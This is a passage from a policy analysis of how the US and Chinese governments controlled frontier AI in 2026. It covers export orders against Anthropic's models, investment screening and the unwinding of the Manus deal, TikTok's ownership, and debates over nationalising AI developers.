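Mayer Brown sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the main export statute, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user, or serving a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

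Neither provision fits the order well. Section 4817 also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it. The word "interim" suggests that officials may sometimes act before such a process is complete, but it does not obviously free them from starting one.

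The difficulty with relying on section 744.22(b) is the restriction's worldwide reach. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military-intelligence use. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Most of those people, such as a nurse in Manchester, have no connection to military intelligence. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer might pose as an ordinary user, and that a provider unable to check nationality can't check for that either. This is a fair point, but it supports a requirement to identify customers at least as well as it supports a ban.

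It is also unclear what item was controlled. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered weights, but Lutnick's letter covered the "models". ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name any such item.

#### Would another law have worked better?

Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could have used sanctions law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A separate emergency order on communications technology was designed for risky imports, so it would be an odd basis for restricting an American service.

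The essay also suggests a defence for Anthropic under the export regulations, which exempt software that has already been widely disseminated. This defence is awkward to combine with the company's best argument, which is that there was no export because users never received the model. If they never received it, it is hard to say that Anthropic had disseminated it to them. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but a judge would probably find the argument that there was no export more convincing.

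Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the company with much less to ask for. Developers themselves have good reason to avoid court. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and a long fight with the government could have spoiled the sale. If other developers avoid court for similar reasons, officials may be able to use this power for years without a judge ruling on it.

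### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law assumes that somebody hands over an identifiable thing. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes what crosses the border with a hosted model as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The export might be the weights, the running service or the model's answers.

#### The weights

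Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights would affect only the developer's foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of these employees might be the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

#### The running service

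The order treated access to the running model as an export. In three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and companies across the industry had relied on them.

In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would change this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The vote is good evidence of what most House members believed, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a statute that Congress passed in 2018. An agency may also change its interpretation of a statute if it gives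 reasons, though Lutnick gave none.

The House drafted the bill mainly with rented chips in mind, but its wording is broader. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* concludes that the law could let BIS control access to American models, depending on its final scope. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

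The bill would give orders like the one in June a firmer legal basis, but providers would still face the main practical problem of identifying foreign users. These would include users inside the United States, since a foreign student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia is a foreign person in a different location from the item.

#### The outputs

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as exports even if the whole service does not. The export regulations define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model's answer explains how to build such a tool, the answer may be controlled technology, and the provider exports it by sending it to a foreigner. This approach could apply even though users of a hosted model never see its weights, since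 it treats the answers as the export.

Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter did not take this approach, because it covered the models by name without mentioning outputs or saying which controlled items they might help somebody make. When the government issued the order, the outputs it feared did not exist yet. At most, users might obtain them later, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

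Another limit of Rozenshtein's theory is that it would cover very few answers. A recipe or a contract summary isn't technology for a cyberattack. To ban every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein recognises this, and whether the government could show it depends on the factual dispute between the two sides. The theory would better support a narrower order telling Anthropic to withhold particular kinds of help from foreigners.

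The table shows how much the choice affects whether each event would count as an export. Whether an event would need a licence is a separate question.

| Event | If weights are the export | If access to the service is | If controlled outputs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer at the developer's San Francisco office works on the weights | Yes | Only if the engineer also uses the model | No |
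| A lawyer in Mumbai has the model summarise a contract | No | Yes | No |
| A user in Mumbai gets instructions for building a controlled hacking tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| An American gets the same instructions and emails them to Mumbai | No | No | Yes, by the American |

The last row bears on an objection from the R Street Institute, which notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers to a foreigner. If those answers were controlled technology, ordinary export law would already apply to the American who sent them. That law would be hard to enforce in such cases, but it would at least target the harmful act.

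China's draft comes closest to the first column. A developer in Hangzhou could sell a model's answers to customers in Mumbai without registering each one, and would need permission only to install a restricted model there. Officials can enforce such a rule without checking users' nationality. It also keeps foreign customers dependent on servers that Beijing can reach if it later changes the policy. But a rival can still collect answers for distillation. China loses little by this for now, because its developers publish many of their best weights anyway. The United States has more to lose, since its strongest models are closed.

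### Checking users' nationality

Online services can mostly see only a user's apparent location, which is a poor guide to nationality. The June order covered anyone using the models from abroad, whom a provider could try to block by location. It also covered a German engineer in California, whom a provider could not tell from an American by location. Users can also easily fake their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. R Street points out that sign-up forms do not ask for nationality.

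Many people use a model through a product that another company has built on its API, which makes restrictions harder to enforce because the developer may know the company but not the person typing. Only that company, or the person's employer, could check who is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for these checks.

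A provider could ask everyone for a passport or a residence permit. Suppose it has 100 million users in the United States, 4 per cent of them legally foreign persons, and its check is wrong about 1 per cent of each group. It would wrongly shut out 960,000 citizens and permanent residents and let in 40,000 foreign persons. These figures are invented, but any check on a mostly American population will wrongly exclude many Americans unless it is extremely accurate. People without a passport would have the most trouble. Foreign intelligence services, which officials most want to stop, would be among the most likely to get through because they could borrow or buy an American's account.

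Such checks would also reduce users' privacy, because the provider could link a passport to everything a person had asked. Banks must carry out similar checks under anti-money-laundering laws, but R Street notes that those laws do not apply to AI companies.

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick avoided most of this difficulty by approving organisations and letting their foreign employees use the model, which in effect made each organisation responsible for its own staff. Approving about a hundred organisations is manageable, and it makes more sense than judging people by nationality, since a trusted bank's Indian security engineer is a smaller risk than an American criminal. This approach works for a specialist model such as Mythos 5, but it could not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

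### Did the speed justify the costs?

The strength of the June order was its speed. Anthropic shut both models down less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter, whereas a published rule might have taken months. A mistaken shutdown of a hosted model is also fairly easy to reverse, because the provider can turn the model back on, but officials can't undo the damage if a user builds a serious weapon while they wait. A developer with a new product to sell may be too confident in its own safeguards, so it makes sense for somebody else to have the power to stop it.

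How much evidence officials should need before restricting a model depends on which of two standards they use. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes one that covers a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, and another that covers any model with a sensitive ability. The first spares American companies from restrictions that deny rivals almost nothing. The second lets officials act before they are certain, which matters because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, since officials need not know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects this ease to lead agencies towards the second standard, whether or not it is better.

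Officials seem to have mixed the two standards. They compared Mythos with other models, which suggests they were applying the stricter one. But they acted on a flaw that, according to Anthropic, revealed only what was available elsewhere.

#### How good were the substitutes?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 completed every step of the British institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. An earlier Mythos model succeeded more often. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a one-in-ten success rate would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). GPT-5.5 might therefore have been nearly good enough for a patient attacker. In a real network, though, each failure may alert the defenders, which would make a more reliable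 model considerably more useful. The available substitutes therefore weakened the case for the order but did not eliminate it.

#### Harm to Americans and to defenders

A rule about foreigners cut Americans off from both models, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. The rule also harmed people who were protecting software. The same article reports that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Its members kept Anthropic's other models but lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, or longer if they were overseas, while attackers who relied on other tools were unaffected.

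The settlement also had drawbacks for users. The safeguard that Anthropic added to Fable 5 wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging as dangerous more often, and the system then passed those requests to an older model. Customers paying for the newest model would sometimes have got a weaker one, although Anthropic said it would reduce these errors.

#### A weak process

Anthropic had told the government several times about its planned 9 June release, and officials had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios. Three days after the release, officials gave the company 90 minutes. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors received a written standard specifying which abilities required a licence.

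Liccardo and the other members of Congress asked whether officials had tested every model by the same measure, and who could decide to restore access. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) was still requesting the standards and legal authorities for limiting access to models. Officials may have needed to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could use, but there is less apparent reason to keep the test itself secret.

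The lack of a standard also made it harder for the government to show that it had acted fairly. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even if Sacks was right, other companies could easily have concluded that it was unwise to annoy the administration. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

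Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set by statute and based on technical facts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about procedure. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under its temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Congress could also allow an emergency order that lapses after, say, 14 days unless officials give the developer their evidence and say which ability worries them. Such an order would have been almost as fast in June.

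### Danger or value?

Officials initially asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and withdrawal would have taken it from Americans as well. They limited the restriction to foreigners only when they turned to export law. The initial request is probably the best evidence of their motive, because a government trying to keep a commercial advantage would not want its own companies to lose the product.

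The government's treatment of OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Thomas and colleagues report that on 26 June the company said it was, at the government's request, delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners. That request kept the model from most Americans too. OpenAI had not quarrelled with the administration as Anthropic had, so the case also makes it less likely that the June order was mainly meant to punish Anthropic, though the quarrel may have affected how harshly officials acted.

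Some evidence suggests that officials were concerned about the models' value. They reportedly feared Chinese access to Mythos, which could have allowed it to be copied through distillation. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Miller. But a copy of Mythos without its safeguards would be dangerous as well as valuable, and politicians cite American leadership when discussing almost any technology policy. Lutnick's formal reason for lifting the order was a new assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users.

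Officials also let Fable 5 back onto the world market while its underlying model was still, according to Anthropic, the best at finding and exploiting software flaws. They probably would not have done that if their main aim was to keep its commercial value from foreigners. Their plan to strengthen the government's own defences before similar models came out suggests an interest in military value, since a state that gets such a model first can repair its networks before others can.

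## Restricting who may own or control AI companies

The June order restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models but placed no restrictions on the company's owners. An owner can choose who directs research, move engineers abroad or tell staff to hand over the weights. Since the US government dropped the Diffusion Rule, no general American licence requirement covers closed weights, so a foreign owner could often have them copied abroad legally. Even if a new rule forbade that, the owner could learn a lot by talking to employees, and would control most of the records that officials would need to detect a breach.

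Owning shares in a company doesn't always bring control over it. An investor with 1 per cent of the shares and a board seat may see plans that an investor with 20 per cent and no vote never sees. Governments therefore have to decide which kinds of ownership worry them. Their tools range from reviewing a foreign investor's purchase to taking over the company.

### Reviewing foreign buyers

In the United States, CFIUS, an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor would get a board seat, access to technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can negotiate conditions, and the President can block or undo a deal.

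No US president has publicly blocked the purchase of a frontier AI developer, probably because no foreign company has seriously tried to buy one. The nearest cases involve AI chips. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain AI, a small American chip designer. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was able to invest in the chipmaker Cerebras after agreeing to take non-voting shares.

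Britain requires buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also review deals that transfer only technology, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. EU countries make their own decisions on foreign investment, but in December 2025 negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory for several technologies, including AI. No European government has publicly blocked the purchase of a frontier developer.

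China's review system dates from 2021 and covers defence, important information technology and other key technologies. Officials used it in April 2026 to undo Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus does not train its own models. Its agent runs on Western ones, according to *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company in May 2025. Manus closed its Chinese offices that July and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The move helped it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

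Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country.

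The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, issued the order on 27 April. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the commission's security review office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement did not name Meta. Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law.

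#### Why officials used the investment rules

The commerce ministry had first mentioned export controls and rules on sending data abroad. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that neither gives officials the power to undo a change of owner. Competition law might have, but a case would have been slow and required evidence and published reasons. The 2021 review measures let officials act quickly without giving reasons, though they had never before used them to unwind a completed deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the order was probably also the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI.

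China's claim to jurisdiction was ambitious. The legal publisher Chambers notes that the sale appeared to take place outside China, since the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller a Singaporean one. According to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, the claim relied on Manus's remaining connections to China, such as its founders, its data and the origin of its technology. O'Melveny suggests that officials referred to a "project" rather than a particular company so that they could look past the Singapore registration.

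Beijing's leverage over Meta and the founders may have mattered more than its legal jurisdiction. Reuters noted that it was unclear how Beijing would enforce an order against a Singaporean company. But Beijing could keep the two founders in China, and Chinese advertisers had supplied about 11 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2024. Founders who had stayed in Singapore and a buyer with no business in China would have had much less reason to obey.

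#### What the order achieved

By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus said it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the sale (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). The founders and investors bought the company back (Stenlund, 2026, *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*). In October Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and the Chinese internet group Tencent also invested.

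Chinese officials could not take back what Meta had learned from several months of working with Manus, whose staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. But the business Beijing recovered was growing fast. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report that annualised revenue had risen from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June. Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China and a later listing in Hong Kong, which would bring it closer to Chinese regulators than it was before the sale.

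The order looks more like an attempt to protect value than a response to danger, because Manus had been selling its agent to foreigners throughout and the order did not stop those sales. Officials may also have wanted something to bargain with, since Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-May. The officials gave no reasons, so neither motive is certain.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, defended the decision under a headline denying that it banned AI companies from going abroad. The Singapore lecturer Ben Chester Cheong took a similar view, telling Reuters he expected companies would have to prove that their management, research and data had really moved. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator was also tightening its treatment of offshore holding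 structures. Since October, exporters have also had to register foreign takeovers of listed technology with China's commerce ministry. These rules will probably stop some sales like Manus's. They may also persuade some founders to start their companies in Singapore before they have anything Beijing would want to keep, so China would lose them earlier.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Later that month China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance would need a licence from the Chinese government to sell the algorithm that chooses which videos users see. American courts blocked Trump's accompanying ban on the app, and no sale took place.

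Congress tried again in April 2024, with a law that gave ByteDance until the following January to sell TikTok or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump, who was about to return to office, chose not to enforce it. His Attorney General justified this in letters to Apple, Google and Oracle. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, describes the letters' argument as a radical theory of presidential power, because it would let a President set aside Congress's foreign-affairs laws. The app stayed online for a year after the deadline while the US and Chinese governments negotiated.

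#### Who holds what now

The January 2026 settlement put the American version of TikTok under a new joint venture. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the venture's shareholders, directors and duties. ByteDance kept the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that TikTok's existing American companies kept the commercial business.

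| Part of TikTok's American business | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Shares in the joint venture | ByteDance 19.9%; Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX 15% each; other investors 35.1% |
| Board | Seven directors, most of them American, including TikTok's chief executive |
| American users' data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Running and retraining the algorithm | The joint venture, with Oracle checking the code |
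| Intellectual property in the algorithm | ByteDance |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | TikTok's existing American companies |

China's export listing probably helps explain why ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. The company also had its own reasons to keep the technology, which it uses in its Chinese app, Douyin. Fortune (2026) described the result as a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The arrangement lets the company keep earning money from American users.

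The 2024 law set two conditions for a sale. The first was that no foreign adversary could still control the app. The law defined control partly as a stake of 20 per cent or more, so ByteDance's 19.9 per cent is just under the limit. The second was that the sale had to rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the algorithm. Licensing the algorithm is much harder to reconcile with this condition. The administration says the venture runs the code itself, retrains it on American data and has Oracle inspect it. That could be enough if the checks are thorough, but Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in May that the venture had disclosed little about them.

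#### When does a minority shareholder "own" a company?

A separate 2022 law banned TikTok from government devices if the app came from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means a controlling stake. Its most practical argument was that a controlling shareholder could order the company to pass data to China, whereas a minority shareholder could not overrule a board that had forbidden it.

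The lawyers also quoted a court's remark that a reasonable person could think a company's largest shareholder owns or controls it. That weakens their case, because ByteDance is the venture's largest single shareholder. They avoided the problem by combining the stakes of Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, which total 45 per cent, and treating the three as the owner. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the opinion for deciding that "owned" no longer meant owned. In August the White House budget director let officials use the app on government devices again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

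The argument about votes is reasonable for data but weaker for the algorithm, since a company can influence a product through a licence without holding any votes. The opinion also held that ByteDance had not "developed" the new version, because the venture was retraining the algorithm. If other officials applied that reasoning to AI models, an American company that fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi could argue that the result was no longer Chinese, even though nearly all of its abilities came from the original Chinese model.

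### Limits on investing abroad

An executive order of August 2023 began restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. It was meant to withhold the contacts, advice and reputation that American investors bring with their money. Under the Treasury's rule, in force since January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must notify the Treasury if they invest in one developing a model trained with more than 10²³. Lower computing thresholds or outright bans apply to some biological, military and surveillance systems. In December 2025 Congress put the restrictions into statute and extended them to more countries and technologies.

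The compute limit is a tenth of the one in China's draft export list, but DeepSeek-V3 would still have fallen below it. That model, the basis of the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. An American fund could have invested in its developer after notifying the Treasury, unless one of the other bans applied. The limit is even less suited to a company like Manus, which had no large model of its own.

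Investors have to judge for themselves whether the rule covers a deal, so there is no public list of blocked investments in frontier developers. Semafor reported in 2025 that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about its stake in Manus. The rule may have had more effect on where founders register their companies. It made American money hard to get in China, which gave Manus a reason to move to Singapore and so helped cause the dispute with Beijing.

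### Keeping staff in the country

A government may also try to keep a developer's engineers, and their know-how, in the country. Chinese law lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they might harm national security. Travel restrictions have affected the founders of Manus and, reportedly, the frontier developer DeepSeek. In early 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

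The United States has nothing similar for AI staff. In 1958 the Supreme Court treated the right to travel abroad as part of constitutionally protected liberty, so a general ban on engineers leaving would probably fail. American officials rely on laws that restrict what people may disclose, such as export rules and trade-secret law.

An exit ban stops an engineer from working abroad, but colleagues abroad keep what they already know. It may also discourage talented people from returning, since a Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose her passport at home has a good reason to stay.

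### State shareholdings

A government can also become a shareholder, usually when a company needs its money or permission. Even a very small stake may give it influence. Legis1 reports that a firm backed by China's internet regulator holds 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary with licences to some of the group's core technology, and that the stake comes with a board seat. ByteDance is one of China's leading AI developers. Z.ai, another frontier developer, took investment from several Chinese city governments in 2025.

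The US government has recently acquired stakes or veto rights in companies outside frontier AI. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel two months earlier, the government received a "golden share", a special share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials veto a foreign sale or the transfer of a research team without buying a large stake.

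As a shareholder, though, the government gains from the company's sales while also deciding which to allow. It might approve a risky export because it would share the profit, or restrict a competitor to protect its investment.

### Compulsory orders

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers', if national defence requires it. It also lets officials demand information, and a 2023 executive order used this power to make developers report large training runs. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

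Nobody has yet used the Act to make a frontier developer build or supply a model, although the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 before designating the company a supply-chain risk. Courts might not uphold such an order. The regulations allow a company to refuse an order for something it does not supply, so a developer could argue that a version of its model without safeguards is a different product. Officials could answer that the weights are the same and that removing the safeguards is a small change. Their argument is stronger if the safeguards are a separate filter than if removing them requires retraining the model.

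Chinese officials have broader powers. The Justice Department's opinion on TikTok cites a Supreme Court finding that Chinese law requires companies to assist or cooperate with intelligence work and lets the government access the private data they hold. A government with these powers has less need to own a developer to direct it.

### Should governments take over frontier AI?

Neither the United States nor China has nationalised a frontier developer. An American President probably could not do so without Congress. When Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

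The best-known forecast of a government takeover is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to start automating AI research and then to advance so quickly that it would determine military power. He argued that start-ups could not protect the weights of such systems from Chinese spies, and that private executives should not decide how to use what would amount to a weapon. He thought a state could provide both the security and a lawful chain of command.

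Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably form a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies, rather than send soldiers to seize the laboratories. The developers would join more or less voluntarily, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI.

No such project was public by December 2026, though the forecast has a year or two left to run. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, gives national laboratories a shared AI platform for science and treats the developers as partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2026 that it might be better for a government to build AGI, but this did not seem very likely to him on the current path.

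#### Partial public control

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the US government will probably gain control piece by piece, through security requirements, contracts, oversight and perhaps shares, and may never need full ownership. Events since then mostly fit this account. In June, for example, officials got early access to Anthropic's future models without buying anything.

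Partial control becomes more attractive as an AI company's value rises, because officials have more reason to want control but a full purchase becomes more expensive. Anthropic's valuation alone is roughly equal to annual US military spending, and the owners would be entitled to a fair price. A golden share or a contract costs far less. Officials could try to lower the purchase price by restricting the company's sales first, but the owners would certainly sue.

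Some proposals for public ownership would share income from AI without giving the government control. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. A fund with ordinary minority shares could pay people dividends but have no control over whether a company moves a model abroad.

#### Objections to a takeover

A single national project could give a few people enormous power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace many of them. If one project had the only such system, whoever controlled it would face few checks. Supporters of a government takeover reply that a chief executive with the same system would be even less accountable, since voters and courts have some hold over a government.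 That reply is fair if the alternative is a private monopoly, but it is less convincing while several developers compete, because each can now expose or match what the others do.

A takeover would probably also drive away staff. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, who generally can't get the security clearance needed for secret work. Even Americans often wait most of a year for clearance. Other researchers would refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. Some researchers might join a national project out of patriotism, as physicists did in the 1940s, but the country was at war then, and the physicists had no rival employers offering them millions of dollars.

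Moving a laboratory's staff and computers into secure government sites could also slow its work. If the move stopped new training for four months, the delay would be longer than the best closed models' lead over downloadable ones, by Raschka's December figure. Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead is worth little if spies can copy the weights. The delay is therefore worth accepting if theft is likely and the new security works, but a developer that improved its own defences might get much of the same protection sooner.

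*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that China would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance, and might sabotage it or start its own. A large secret site would be hard to hide from satellites. Partial control would probably alarm Beijing less, but it would also do less to prevent espionage, Aschenbrenner's main worry. A golden share, for example, lets a government block a company's sale but doesn't keep employees from copying the weights.

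## Government control over release and use

Even without owning shares in a developer, a government can influence when the developer releases a model, who gets it first and how they may use it. In 2026, American officials pressed developers to hold some models back from the public while demanding fewer limits on the government's own use of them.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness and later cut the proposed review of new models from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. PBS reported that Trump told journalists he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

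A 90-day wait for government review could use up a developer's whole lead, since by Raschka's measure an open-weight model matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. A 30-day wait would take up nearly half of that lead, but developers spend weeks testing a model anyway, and the government could do its review at the same time.

The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

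In the text, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with its other trusted partners. Law firms' summaries usually describe them as coming before public release, but the public could wait much longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first.

Trump's AI executive order expressly does not authorise, in its section on frontier models, any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* thinks a President could hardly go further without Congress, because existing security laws offer no obvious basis for requiring developers to submit their models.

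PPC Land (2026) compares the order to the Biden-era reporting requirement that Trump revoked. The resemblance is fairly loose, because the earlier rule did not set aside time for officials to examine a model before release, whereas the 2026 order gives them access to the model itself if the developer agrees.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides which models are covered, rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unpatched. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training their models to do well or badly on it, but also makes the result hard for them to predict. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, it would miss a model whose main danger was in biology.

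### Project Glasswing and GPT-5.6

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and widens access later. Anthropic did this before the executive order existed, when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April and offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The public waited 63 days for a model of the same class, Fable 5, which came out with stronger safeguards.

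Staged release gives defenders a head start, and a hundred customers are much easier to monitor than a hundred million. But a security company with early access gains an advantage over a competitor without it, and a small hospital may have no one lobbying for its inclusion. The June order partly addresses this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. It also gives officials a say in choosing the early users.

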